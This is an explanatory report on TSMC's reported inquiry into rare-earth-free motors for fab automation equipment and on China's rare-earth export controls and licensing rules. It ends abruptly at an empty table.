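# TSMC's search for factory equipment without Chinese rare-earth magnets

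## What TSMC asked its suppliers

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker, meaning it manufactures chips that other companies design and sell. Its chips are used in smartphones, data centres, defence equipment and artificial-intelligence systems, and its customers include Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors. TSMC makes the chips in factories called fabs, which build circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Fabs contain many electric motors, and many of the compact, powerful ones use magnets made with rare earths, a group of 17 metallic elements. Most of the world's rare-earth magnets come from China, which has required export licences for some of them since April 2025.

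On 22 October 2026, Reuters reported that TSMC had asked suppliers about replacing some of these motors. The company asked whether factory-automation equipment, the machines that carry, store and load wafers, could use motors containing no rare earths. Almost all public information about the plan comes from that report.

### Who told Reuters what

TSMC surveyed suppliers about rare-earth-free motors for factory automation, according to three industry executives it had briefed on its plans (China Economic Review, *TSMC seeks alternative to rare earths*, 2026). A dispatch from Taiwan's Central News Agency, published by Newtalk as *路透：台積電探尋稀土零組件替代方案 防中國管制衝擊* (2026), gives the fullest account of these sources. One executive said the reason was concern that supply from China might fail. Two said the discussions were at an early stage and had not led to wide deployment of rare-earth-free equipment.

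Three people support the claim that TSMC asked, two support the claim that little has happened yet, and one supports the motive. *TSMC seeks factory-equipment alternatives to thwart China's rare earths grip, sources say* (Smith, 2026), a reprint of the Reuters story in the magazine *Mining Engineering*, blurs this slightly because its opening sentence attributes both the search for alternatives and the aim of reducing the risk from Beijing's export controls to all three sources. The motive is plausible, but executives who needed a briefing from TSMC probably work outside it, perhaps for its suppliers, who would know more about what TSMC asked for than about why.

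TSMC's question was about feasibility. A company of its size can easily send suppliers such a question, and may do so to learn its options, prepare a specification, or put pressure on the makers of the existing motors. Neither China Economic Review nor Newtalk names a supplier, a type of motor, a fab, a quantity or a deadline. Neither says whether TSMC has only new fabs in mind or would also refit machines already running, which would be far more disruptive.

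TSMC had not immediately responded to a request for comment when the Central News Agency filed its dispatch that evening. Saying that the company "declined to comment" would overstate this, since it may only have missed the reporter's deadline. TSMC seems to have made no later statement. Newtalk's *(影)《晶爆新頭殼》台積電喊「無稀土馬達」 出手終結美中稀土戰？* (2026) returned to the subject on 3 November with a commentator's opinions on the same Reuters story, but no new reporting.

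Unlike the anonymous sources, a TSMC executive, Hou, had earlier commented on the record. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says China's rare earth export restrictions will have limited short-term impact* cites Hou as saying that the company held one to two years of rare-earth supplies and that moving away from Chinese sources would take time. This fits the Reuters account reasonably well, since a company with a stockpile and a slow transition ahead has both reason and time to start asking about motors. The evidence is weaker than it appears, though, because "supplies" may mean the rare earths that chip plants use as materials, which would not help replace a broken motor.

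### How the story grew in the headlines

Other outlets soon described a larger project than Reuters had. The Reuters story was somewhat open to that reading, because its headline used the phrase "factory-equipment alternatives" and its first sentence referred to rare-earth components in general. The story specified motors in automation equipment only further down.

Some accounts of the Reuters story are misleading about which machines are involved. Most readers would take the headline of Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is seeking chipmaking equipment that doesn't contain Chinese rare-earth magnets* to mean process tools, the machines that change or measure the wafer, such as those for lithography, etching and inspection. The article itself describes factory-automation equipment. *TSMC wants to modify factory equipment...* (Kitson, 2026) likewise says TSMC is looking to remove rare earths from its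 "production machines", then describes the question about motors correctly a few paragraphs later. The difference is large in practice because a shuttle that carries boxes of wafers across a building has to be clean and reliable, while a lithography machine has to position a wafer to within a few nanometres, and its maker would not lightly change the motors that do so. Nothing in the published accounts shows that TSMC has asked for such a change.

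The other change concerned the magnets. Both the Tom's Hardware headline and EconoTimes' *TSMC Discusses Fab Motors That Avoid China-Sourced Rare Earths* (2026) turn "free of rare earths" into "free of Chinese rare earths". A motor with rare-earth magnets from a wholly Japanese or American supply chain would fit those headlines but not the executives' description.

Later coverage also lost some of Reuters' qualifications. now財經's *台積電擬降低對華稀土依賴 尋求工廠設備替代方案* (2026), a summary from Hong Kong, still says that talks are early, but attributes the motive to "industry executives", where Reuters cited only one. By 3 November, Newtalk was reporting in a headline that TSMC was calling for rare-earth-free motors, and asking whether this would end the rare-earth war between the United States and China. The commentator in that piece objected that neither TSMC nor Elon Musk can exclude rare earths completely,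 which may well be true, but Reuters did not report that TSMC was trying to.

### What the magnets do

A permanent magnet produces a magnetic field without any electric current to sustain it. In a motor, that field acts on current flowing through coils of wire, and the resulting force turns the shaft. In the simplest case, a straight wire at right angles to the field, the force is

F = B × I × L

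where B is the strength of the field, I the current and L the length of the wire. If a weaker magnet halves B, the motor needs twice the current or twice the wire for the same push. Doubling the current is expensive, because the heat in a given wire grows with the square of the current and so rises fourfold. Adding wire makes the motor bigger. Designers who want a small, cool, responsive motor therefore want a strong magnet, and the strongest contain rare earths.

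The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy and mineral supply, describes the materials in its April 2026 study *Rare Earth Elements*. The 17 elements are the 15 lanthanides plus scandium and yttrium. They are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust, but deposits worth mining are uncommon, and the elements are so chemically similar that they are hard to separate. Neodymium-iron-boron magnets hold over 90% of the rare-earth magnet market; praseodymium, a closely related element, often replaces part of the neodymium. Samarium-cobalt magnets make up most of the rest. They tolerate heat and corrosion better but cost more, and their typical buyers are aerospace and defence firms. The IEA estimates that motors with rare-earth magnets use about 20–40% less energy than ordinary motors.

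Neodymium magnets become easier to demagnetise as they heat up. A motor's own coils can both heat the magnets and produce an opposing field that demagnetises them. Small additions of dysprosium or terbium raise a magnet's resistance to demagnetisation, called coercivity, and allow the best neodymium magnets to work at up to 230°C. Both elements are heavy rare earths, which are scarcer and more expensive than neodymium. A motor that stays cool may need little or none of them. How far the present controls apply to the motors in TSMC's automation equipment depends on how much of these elements they contain, which the coverage of TSMC's request does not specify.

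### How much of the supply is Chinese

Tom's Hardware puts China's share of "finished permanent magnets" at 95%. The figure probably comes from the IEA, whose press release *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* gives China "almost 95%" of permanent magnet production. The IEA study itself gives 94% for 2024, and only for sintered magnets, the strongest kind. Manufacturers make these by pressing alloy powder and heating it until it fuses. China's share of bonded magnets, in which a polymer holds the powder together, was 80%. Bonded magnets are weaker and cheaper and go mostly into appliances and electronics.

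The 94% figure is more relevant to industrial motors. China's share grew to that level only recently. In 2005 it made about half of the world's sintered magnets, and Japan made nearly all the rest. Japan was still the second-largest producer in 2024, with around 5%. The Chinese share of the magnets in TSMC's own equipment would be a better measure of the company's exposure than any global share, but it is not public. A fab's suppliers might buy more from Japan than the world average suggests, because Japanese producers concentrate on high-performance magnets.

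### Three ways to change one motor

Reducing the dependence can mean at least three things, and they differ in cost and in the protection they give. Suppose that a shuttle on a ceiling rail runs on a motor with neodymium magnets, that the magnets contain a little dysprosium, and that a factory in China made them. (The example is invented, since the published accounts do not identify the machines.)

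TSMC could ask for a motor without rare earths. The supplier would then use another kind of magnet, or a design that needs no permanent magnets. EconoTimes mentions ferrite, a cheap iron-based ceramic, and TrendForce's *From Rare Earth-Free Magnets to New Supply Chains* describes Niron Magnetics, a company that makes magnets from iron and nitrogen. The motor's supply would no longer depend on Chinese rare-earth licences, whatever elements Beijing adds to its list, or on mines in Myanmar, which produced over 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024. The motor might still contain other Chinese parts, including ferrite. Because it is a different motor, perhaps heavier or hotter, it would also have to pass qualification, the testing that a changed part or machine must go through before a fab uses it in production.

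A smaller step would be to keep the motor and ask for a heavy-rare-earth-free magnet, one with neodymium but no dysprosium or terbium. Those two elements bring a neodymium magnet under the April 2025 controls. They are also expensive outside China. In July 2026 the IEA found that both cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. The magnet could still come from a Chinese factory, so a change in the rules would remain a risk. In October 2025 China announced that it would add five more elements to its list, before suspending the wider rules, and it could one day add neodymium. The new magnet may also have less margin against heat unless its maker finds another way to restore it.

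The third possibility is a non-Chinese magnet. The motor can stay the same, including the dysprosium in its magnets, so this is the easiest option for the engineers, though often the hardest for the buyers. How much protection it gives depends on which stages of production have left China. Rare earths are mined, separated into pure oxides, and then made into metal, alloy and finally magnets. China had 60% of the mining and 91% of the refining of magnet rare earths in 2024, according to the IEA. If a Japanese factory presses the shuttle's magnets from Chinese alloy, TSMC no longer needs a licence for the magnet, but the Japanese factory may need one for the dysprosium in it. This is a practical concern because in January 2026 China tightened its export controls on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) bound for Japan. Even with no Chinese input at any stage, TSMC would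 have to compete with carmakers for a small and expensive supply of magnets.

Taiwan's government has taken up this last approach. Kitson reports that it is funding the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a state-backed laboratory, and plans to have a pilot production facility within three years that should meet about half of the island's rare-earth needs. Domestic supply would help a company that still used non-Chinese rare earths in its motors much more than one that had removed rare earths altogether.

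The best of the three options for a company depends partly on which supply problems it expects. *中國稀土管制升級 台灣慎防供應鏈失去彈性*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, argued that Taiwan should worry less about a sudden, total halt in Chinese exports than about licences, checks on end use, price swings and delivery times. A rare-earth-free motor avoids all of these problems as far as the magnet is concerned. A non-Chinese magnet avoids the paperwork only if no earlier stage of production requires a Chinese licence, and it may cost more.

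Taken literally, the executives' account means that TSMC asked about the most demanding of the three changes. One executive said the motive was fear of disruption from China, but a secure supply of non-Chinese magnets would address that fear just as well. Perhaps TSMC doubts that such a supply will exist in time, or wants motors that no future rule could affect. People in the industry may also use "rare-earth-free" loosely, in which case TSMC might accept a magnet from Japan. The literal reading is more natural, but the Reuters report relies on three unnamed sources and no document, so it cannot rule out the looser one.

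## The main views on how to deal with the dependence

Asking suppliers for rare-earth-free motors makes sense only if Chinese licensing might interrupt a fab and new motors are a good safeguard. Informed people dispute both points. In October 2025 Taiwan's economy ministry and a senior TSMC executive said that chipmakers faced little immediate danger. Others take the danger more seriously but would buy the magnets elsewhere rather than replace them. The Chinese government says its licences protect national security and do not restrict lawful civilian trade. If so, an ordinary buyer would have little reason to redesign anything.

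### Remove rare earths from the motors

Reuters reported little of TSMC's reasoning beyond one executive's mention of a feared disruption. Newtalk adds, as background not attributed to the executives, that a shortage of these specialised parts could disrupt chip production and so affect TSMC's customers.

TSMC could make a fuller argument for paying more, although it has not done so in public. A motor costs little compared with the plant it runs in. The Deep Dive's *Is TSMC's Rare Earth Supply Really About To Run Out?* (2025) puts TSMC's original plan for three fabs in Arizona at US$65 billion. If a motor fails and the fab has no spare, the machine stops, and in a highly automated plant the process tools it feeds may have to wait. The loss depends on how many wafers the fab fails to finish, and hardly at all on the price of the motor. TSMC could therefore sensibly pay several times the old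 price for a motor it can always replace, as long as the extra cost is less than the chance of a shortage multiplied by the damage a shortage would do. Outsiders cannot calculate this, because TSMC does not publish the damage and they can only guess at the chance, which depends on Beijing.

China's October 2025 export controls, now suspended, suggest why a buyer might want to do more than switch to Japanese magnets. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a translation and summary from a research centre at Georgetown University, the rules require foreign as well as Chinese exporters to get Beijing's approval for goods containing even traces of certain Chinese rare earths. Under such a rule, a Japanese magnet can need a Chinese licence, and the buyer may have to trace its metal back through an alloy maker and a refinery to find out. The buyer of a motor with no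 rare earths avoids that check. Whether TSMC reasoned this way is conjecture.

Carmakers have taken this approach for longer. Japanese companies began to look harder for substitutes after tension between China and Japan in 2010 drew attention to rare-earth exports, according to *不想被中國卡咽喉！日本車廠全面投入「無稀土」研發* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN. Mitsuba, a parts maker, has mass-produced a rare-earth-free motor since 2023, first for the windscreen wipers of the Honda Accord. Astemo, another parts maker, has developed one that can drive an electric car and uses mainly iron-based material instead of the usual neodymium magnets. It aims to have the motor in production cars around 2030.

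Nissan and Honda have gone less far. The latest Nissan Leaf contains about 90% less heavy rare earth than the first model, and in 2016 Honda and Daido Steel developed a motor with magnets free of heavy rare earths. A Japanese supply chain "without rare earths" can therefore mean quite different things, and the only fully rare-earth-free motor that SETN describes as already in mass production is for a wiper. Honda's motor came six years after the scare of 2010 and Mitsuba's came thirteen years after it, though neither company necessarily started work at once.

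Indian carmakers and their suppliers had less time, because their stocks of rare-earth magnets would last only until December 2025. In October they were speeding up tests of ferrite magnets, which they regarded as less efficient but politically safer, according to people cited by Taipei Times (2025).

A carmaker needs magnets for every car it builds, so if it loses its supply, production stops once its stock runs out. A fab needs them only for spares and new machines, because its existing motors keep running. The carmakers' example therefore shows that large industrial buyers will accept a worse magnet when they think a shortage is near, but not that a chipmaker should. However, TSMC buys many new machines. Domino Theory's *Taiwan Tech Update* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the company was speeding up its construction in Arizona, had agreed to build a second fab in Japan and was about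 to start on another in Taichung.

### Fabs are already protected

China announced its October 2025 controls on 9 October. Three days later, Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs said that the newly controlled elements were different from those Taiwan's chip processes need, and that it expected no significant impact on chip manufacturing for the time being. It added that Taiwan got the rare-earth products it needed mainly from Europe, the United States and Japan, according to *Taiwan sees no significant impact on chip sector* (2025), a Reuters report reprinted by The Star. The ministry was more concerned about supply chains for electric vehicles and drones.

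Another Reuters report from the same day, *Taiwan says doesn’t need China for most of its rare earths needs* (Blanchard, 2025), names the same three sources of supply but quotes the ministry as saying that the impact on the chip industry "still requires further stocktaking and assessment". Bloomberg carried the more confident version in *Taiwan Sees No Major Impact on Chips From China’s Export Curbs* (Tam, 2025). Reuters may have quoted two parts of one statement, or the ministry may have revised its text during the day. Either way, the ministry had had three days to study the new rules, so "no significant impact" was a first estimate.

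The minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told reporters at the legislature on Monday 13 October that Taiwan's chip industry buys most of its rare earths indirectly, inside materials from Japan and equipment from the United States, and comparatively little directly from China. Chang Shao-wen (2025), of the Taiwanese financial news site Anue, also reports him saying that rare earths usually make up a small part of a product's cost, which implies that a chipmaker could absorb higher prices. But some rare earths for high-power motors in drones and electric vehicles had already become more expensive since April, and TaiwanPlus' *China Rare Earth Export Controls Anger US, Concern Taiwan Tech Sector* quotes Kung as expecting "some indirect impact on Taiwan".

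These statements are less relevant to motors than they seem. On the Sunday, the ministry compared the five elements that China had just added to its list with the rare earths that chip processes consume. The five did not include dysprosium and terbium, which some motor magnets contain and which had been under licence since April. Kung's remark about equipment is more relevant, because American machines arrive with their motors installed. But buying magnets this way only shifts the problem to the machine's maker, who must still find magnets for the next machine and for spare parts.

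The other much-quoted reassurance came from Cliff Hou (侯永清), a senior vice president and co-chief operating officer of TSMC. He also chaired the Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association (TSIA), which held its annual meeting on 23 October 2025, according to Digitimes' *TSMC’s Cliff Hou calls for a stronger Taiwan chip ecosystem* (2025). Hou made his remarks on rare earths in a question-and-answer session, apparently at that meeting, so he was probably speaking as TSIA chairman, though most headlines treated him as speaking for TSMC.

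It is also unclear whose stocks he meant. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC has one to two years of supplies, but *TSMC Official Claim ‘Rare Earths’ Supply Chain Is Steady In The Shorter-Term* quotes the original Digitimes report as stating that "their suppliers currently have sufficient inventory". The stocks could belong to TSMC, or to companies that supply TSMC or the association's other members. Tom's Hardware separately mentions that the association expected no significant impact within the next couple of years, so the figure for TSMC's supplies may have started as a forecast for the industry.

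Hou said that moving to suppliers in Australia and other regions would take time, so he was not arguing that TSMC could leave things as they were. The headline of the Digitimes report, Chen and Strom's *TSMC's Hou confident rare earth reserves stable in short term*, goes on to mention moves to reduce reliance on China. Supplies lasting one to two years from October 2025 would run out between October 2026 and October 2027, and TSMC's question about motors became public at the start of that period. The timing may well be a coincidence, because a company that can still buy under licence can also refill its stocks. Hou's figure is now more than a year old, and it does not show how long anyone's supplies would last today.

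In the same month, a post on X gave a much more alarming figure, saying that TSMC had only 30 days of rare earths left and that its chairman, C.C. Wei, had confirmed it. The Deep Dive traced the claim to a press conference at the Taiwan Affairs Office, the Chinese government body that handles relations with Taiwan. A reporter there had asked about unnamed foreign media that had supposedly quoted Wei giving this warning about the Arizona plant. The claim deserves no weight, because The Deep Dive found no company filing to support it and the person who posted it admitted that no English-language outlet had reported it.

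A more political argument is that China would not dare to act. Chris McGuire, a national security official under President Biden, made a version of this argument on the ChinaTalk podcast, quoted by Domino Theory. To force TSMC to obey its rules, China would have to threaten to shut the company's products out of the Chinese market, and McGuire called that "a very empty threat" because China would suffer more. This is a persuasive reason to doubt that China would ban TSMC's chips, but a weaker reason to think the supply of magnets is safe. Beijing could refuse or delay a licence for a batch of magnets without banning any chips, and the magnets might be on their way to a motor maker that TSMC has never dealt with.

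The optimists have some evidence for their view. When Reuters reported TSMC's request, the April 2025 controls had been in force for a year and a half, and neither Newtalk nor China Economic Review mentions a fab that had lost production because it couldn't get magnets.

Japan is the weak point in Taiwan's supply. On the day of the ministry's statement, Kristy Hsu, an economist at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, warned that Japanese semi-finished products and components often involve Chinese rare earths or Chinese refining. She argued in Focus Taiwan's *China's new rare earth export curbs could hit Taiwan hard* (2025) that much of Taiwan's supply therefore depends indirectly on China. Two months later, the Australian New Zealand Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan put the direct dependence far higher than the ministry had, at more than 95% of Taiwan's rare-earth imports,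 in a white paper summarised in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan chip sector urged to reduce reliance on China's rare earths* (2025).

The chamber and the ministry may be counting different things. The chamber's figure seems to refer to the roughly 3,000 tonnes of rare-earth elements that Taiwan imports each year for manufacturing. The ministry was talking about products and derivatives that contain rare earths, such as a finished component from Japan. Both could be right. If so, the ministry's figure shows where the goods were last manufactured, but not where the metal in them came from. The metal's origin can matter as much to a chipmaker worried about a Chinese licence.

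### Keep the magnets and change their source

If Japanese components depend on Chinese metal, one remedy is to supply the Japanese factories with metal from elsewhere, so that the motors don't have to change. The chamber proposed that Taiwan, Australia and Japan form a partnership to do this. Australia has the largest share of rare-earth mining outside China, Japan has advanced processing, and Taiwan has the chip industry that needs the products. The chamber represents Australian and New Zealand businesses, so it has reason to favor a plan that begins with Australian mines. The plan does, however, address Hsu's objection, while simply buying more from Japan would not.

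Taiwan's government has been moving in this direction since the October controls, despite its assurances about chips. In the same week as those assurances, Kung said the government would encourage local companies to recycle and refine rare earths, according to Taipei Times. In early 2026 he said Taiwanese officials would assess American deposits, aiming to refine the minerals in Taiwan, as Arab News reported. By June Taiwan was looking to buy rare earths from the United States and was in talks with Australia and Canada, according to Taipei Times (2026). Raymond Greene, who heads the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, said Washington was also working with allies on new sources and sturdier processing capacity, Kitson reports.

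The commentator Chiang (江泰槿) gave the most direct reply to TSMC, objecting that nobody can exclude rare earths completely. Newtalk, which reported the objection on 3 November 2026, calls Chiang an expert in its headline but does not mention a field or an employer.

The objection works better as advice to Taiwan than as an answer to TSMC's question about one class of motor. Chiang pointed out that motors, fans, lasers and other products contain rare earths. A new motor for wafer shuttles would not reduce the need for rare earths in lasers, but a new source of rare earths could supply the makers of both. That would matter more to someone responsible for a whole economy than to someone buying shuttles for one company.

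Taiwan has no rare-earth mines, so Chiang's preferred source is the "urban mine", meaning the rare earths in discarded equipment. Chiang said this scrap is scattered over many kinds of product, and the magnets are often buried in plastic or other materials. Someone therefore has to take each device apart, which takes labour and is subject to environmental rules. Chiang also warned that if the law classes the material as waste, a recycler may not be allowed to process it, even with good technology. Chiang proposes first counting how much recoverable material Taiwan produces in a year, and then changing the law so that companies can treat it as a resource.

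Chiang also wanted numerical targets and gave the European Union's as a model. Under its Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024, the EU aims by 2030 to

- mine 10% of what it needs at home,
- process 40%,
- recycle 25%, and
- depend on no single outside country for more than 65%.

The last item is the most relevant to a place without mines, since a buyer can meet it by spreading its orders. Finally, Chiang suggested that Taiwan and its neighbours build a shared reserve of raw materials, and cited Japanese investment in Australia as a precedent.

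Nobody can say whether the urban mine is large enough for recycling to matter until somebody does the count that Chiang recommends. Oxides pass through several factories before they become magnets, so a shared reserve of raw materials would help a fab in an emergency only if a magnet maker outside China had spare capacity to use them. Newtalk reports no proposal on the reserve's size, members or contents. Members would also have to settle who goes first when they run short at the same time. President Trump's administration has set up a national stockpile of critical minerals in the United States, but Taiwan is not formally part of it.

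### Beijing's case for licensing

The Chinese government does not accept that foreign buyers, at least those with civilian purposes, have a dependence to escape. It gave its reasons on 4 April 2025, when the commerce ministry and the customs administration began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. Their joint notice, No. 18 of 2025, gives the purposes as protecting national security and interests and meeting international obligations, such as preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the same day that the materials had both military and civilian uses and that controlling such goods was normal international practice, according to a translation in a Japanese briefing on the controls (2025). The spokesperson added that China was ready to discuss the matter through its export-control dialogues with other governments and wished to promote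 lawful trade.

Formally, the controls are a licensing system rather than a ban. Exporters apply to the commerce ministry, which considers the goods and their use and can approve legitimate civilian orders. The October 2025 controls extended this system. In Notice No. 61 of 2025, the ministry again gave national security as the purpose and directed officials to refuse, in principle, applications involving foreign military users, companies on China's control and watch lists, and weapons, terrorism or military uses. Chinese officials defended these rules by pointing to the military applications of rare earths at a time of "frequent military conflict" (quoted in The Star).

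Beijing can fairly say that others do the same. Hsu, who expected the October rules to hurt Taiwan, also thought they closely mirrored the American Foreign Direct Product Rule, which Washington uses to control foreign goods made with American technology. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) notes a similar resemblance. It also reports that the ministry's spokesman presented the measures as a response to the risk that buyers would divert materials to forbidden uses, and to an American decision of 29 September to extend export restrictions to the affiliates and subsidiaries of listed companies.

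That second reason has little to do with non-proliferation. China can also bargain with a rule that answers an American rule, and Tom's Hardware describes the dispute in those terms. China restricted exports in April as President Trump announced his tariffs, and relented in July when Washington dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software, though the April licensing system remained. PwC's *中国によるレアアースの輸出規制* (2026), a Japanese report, describes an April 2020 speech that also suggests an interest in leverage. In it, Xi Jinping reportedly said that China should deepen the dependence of the world's industrial chains on it, so that it could retaliate against foreigners who cut off its supplies and deter them from trying. The speech framed this as defensive, but a Taiwanese buyer's licence could still depend on what Washington does next.

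Another argument is that controls help markets to plan. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, said in November 2026 that China's controls send clear signals, so companies can anticipate changes in their supply chains. Zhou was speaking about other materials, including gallium and germanium, just after China had extended its suspension of a ban on exporting them to the United States. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, states that the previous suspension ran for a year and the new one lasts two months, to 27 January 2027. This rather weakens Zhou's argument, because two months is a short time for a company that has to order machines.

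The promise of civilian trade is also harder to apply to TSMC than to a maker of washing machines. The motors that carry wafers are civilian parts, but the chips on those wafers go into defence equipment as well as telephones, which could give an official a reason to refuse a licence. In a possible warning for TSMC's suppliers, China's commerce ministry put 20 Japanese entities, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list in February 2026 because it could not verify the end users and end uses of dual-use goods, according to Global Times. The published statements do not make clear how Beijing would classify a supplier to TSMC, so a company making contingency plans might reasonably assume that licences would be refused.

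### Where the views agree and where they part

A person or organisation can hold several of these positions at once. Hou reportedly thought supplies were safe for a year or two but wanted other sources for later. The economy ministry has played down the danger to chips while looking for American, Australian and Canadian rare earths. TSMC could use rare-earth-free motors in its wafer-handling machines and still need non-Chinese magnets for its process tools. A company can believe that Beijing will grant most civilian licences, as Beijing implies, and still want a backup in case it refuses one. TSMC's inquiry could also help Chiang's urban mine in a small way, because a fab that replaced its motors would have old magnets to recycle.

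The real disagreements are about facts, or about forecasts that rest on facts. Much of the confidence in existing protection would disappear if Japanese supply could stop on a decision in Beijing. Redesigning motors would be a waste of effort if the motors in question need no licensed magnets in the first place. Someone trying to choose between the views would need answers to five questions:

1. What do China's controls cover, and how has Beijing applied them? Beijing's assurances depend on this, and so does the ministry's belief that the controlled elements are not the ones chipmakers need.
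2. Which machines in a chip plant use rare-earth magnets? Kung and Hou spoke mostly of rare earths in general, and TSMC asked about automation equipment in particular.
3. Can motors without rare earths do the work? Japanese carmakers are betting that they can, while Chiang doubts that anyone can do without the elements entirely.
4. Can factories outside China make enough magnets, and soon enough for a chipmaker to rely on them?
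5. Is it better to replace the motors or to stockpile them, given that a fab needs only so many spares?

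## What China's controls cover and how they have been applied

Chinese exporters need a licence for goods on China's control list and can ship other goods as before, so a motor maker's exposure depends on what its magnets contain. The current list comes from *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), which China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and customs administration issued in April with immediate effect.

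The notice covers seven elements: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. For each one it lists the metal, the oxide, other compounds, certain alloys, and the "targets" from which chipmakers and other manufacturers deposit thin films. It also lists three kinds of magnet:

- samarium-cobalt magnets,
- neodymium-iron-boron magnets containing terbium, and
- neodymium-iron-boron magnets containing dysprosium.

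Neodymium is not on the list, although Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan says its chip fabs are safe from China’s rare-earth crackdown* says earlier restrictions focused on "neodymium and dysprosium". A neodymium magnet with no dysprosium or terbium therefore needs no licence. But the notice sets no minimum content for either element, so read literally, it would cover a magnet with a trace of dysprosium from recycled scrap.

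Finished motors are not on the list either. An explanatory note defines the magnet entries as "magnets or magnetic powders", and the notice mentions no motors or machines. A Chinese factory that builds a dysprosium-bearing magnet into a motor can apparently export the motor without the licence it would need for the loose magnet. If the makers of TSMC's automation equipment buy complete motors from China, the April 2025 controls may not affect those purchases. It is less clear whether the controls cover a rotor, the spinning part that carries the magnets.

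Exporters of unlisted magnets, such as those without heavy rare earths, do not need a licence, but they must still state on the customs declaration whether the goods are controlled. If customs officers doubt the answer, they can hold the shipment while they ask questions or have the magnets tested. The notice gives reference customs codes for the metals and oxides but none for the magnets, so an officer cannot tell from a code whether a magnet contains dysprosium.

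### How an exporter gets a licence

The licence procedure comes from the Export Control Law of 2020 and the dual-use regulations that took effect in December 2024. The Chinese law firm Han Kun describes the regulations as filling in the law's detail on controlled goods, applications and compliance. For a magnet, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The Chinese exporter checks the magnet against the list. Dysprosium goods, for example, have control numbers beginning 1C905.
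2. The foreign customer supplies a document naming the end user and the end use. The end user also promises not to change the use or pass the goods to anyone else without permission.
3. The exporter applies to MOFCOM with that document, the sales contract and a technical description of the goods.
4. MOFCOM reviews the application, with other departments if it chooses, and has 45 working days from accepting it to decide.
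5. If MOFCOM approves, the exporter presents the licence to customs.

Forty-five working days is about nine weeks, and the wait is longer if MOFCOM sends the application back for missing documents before accepting it. Nine weeks would be a very long wait for a fab with a stopped machine and no spare motor, though a carmaker can plan around it.

When deciding whether to refuse an export, officials must by law consider national security and interests, China's international obligations, how sensitive the goods are, where they are going, who will use them and for what, and the exporter's record. A civilian buyer has a good case under these criteria but no guarantee of approval, because officials can interpret "national interests" broadly.

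The end-user document also lets Beijing see who receives a magnet after the first foreign buyer. A Chinese magnet may go to a motor maker in Japan, then to a machine builder, then to a fab in Taiwan. The April notice does not specify which of them is the end user when a magnet is built into a larger product, so a cautious exporter might ask for the names of all three.

### What the October 2025 controls would add

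On 9 October 2025 China announced a much wider package of six notices. Two of them matter most for motors.

MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告 2025 年第 57 号* (Notice No. 57, 2025) adds holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the list. The holmium entry includes permanent magnets that contain holmium. Some manufacturers add holmium to neodymium magnets, and a magnet maker that used it to replace dysprosium and avoid a licence would need one again.

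Notice No. 61 deals with goods outside China. According to the translation by CSET, a foreign company would need MOFCOM's permission before exporting

- goods made abroad in which certain Chinese rare earths account for at least 0.1% of the value,
- goods made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, separating or smelting rare earths, making magnets, or recycling, and
- goods of Chinese origin that the company is sending on to another country.

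All three rules apply only to goods on the notice's own list. That list includes the same three kinds of magnet as the April notice, plus "parts, components, and modules" that contain them, such as motors. Only forms of the seven April elements count towards the 0.1%, so neodymium and the five October additions do not.

The notice covers a neodymium-iron-boron magnet only if it contains dysprosium or terbium, and it does not mention cerium. Some press accounts made the rule sound broader. TrendForce's *China’s Toughest Rare-Earth Rules Hit Global Chip Supply* (2025) reported that any foreign-made item with at least 0.1% Chinese rare earths would need a licence, and included neodymium-iron-boron and cerium magnets among its examples.

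Under a separate clause for advanced chips, MOFCOM would decide case by case on goods for developing or producing logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 or more layers. The clause also covers production equipment, test equipment and materials for such chips, and research on artificial intelligence with potential military uses. TSMC's most advanced fabs make chips well below 14 nanometres. Case-by-case review is less favourable to applicants than a presumption of approval, but more favourable than the rule for military users, whom MOFCOM would refuse in principle. Nobody knows how officials would use the clause because it has hardly been applied.

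The 0.1% rule has not taken effect. It was due to start on 1 December 2025, but on 7 November, after Presidents Trump and Xi had met in South Korea, MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告 2025 年第 70 号* (2025) suspended all six notices until 10 November 2026. Only the rule on re-exporting Chinese goods had taken effect immediately, so it applied for about four weeks.

On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to expire, MOFCOM extended it to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, describes the announcement as a short statement with no other details. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, identifies the notice as No. 58 of 2026. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported the newest official step on 24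 November, a similar extension for gallium, germanium and other materials bound for the United States. It does not change the rules on magnets. The April licensing has continued throughout, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter brief, described it as still in force on 1 December.

If the suspension lapses, companies may have no time to adjust. Foreign exporters originally had almost eight weeks to prepare for the 0.1% rule, which was due to start on 1 December 2025. That date has passed, so unless MOFCOM sets a new one, the rule could apply from 11 January. Pillsbury, an American law firm, advised companies to keep tracing the Chinese content in their supply chains during the pause because the legal framework was still in place.

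### A Japanese vehicle with a Chinese magnet

This example uses invented figures to show how the rules work. Suppose a Japanese company builds a vehicle that carries boxes of wafers along a ceiling rail and sells it to a fab in Taiwan for $50,000. The vehicle's two motors together contain 1 kg of neodymium magnets from a Chinese factory. Dysprosium makes up 3% of the magnets' weight, or 30 g, and costs $1,000 a kilogram.

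| Shipment | Chinese licence now? | If the October 2025 controls resumed |
|---|---|---|
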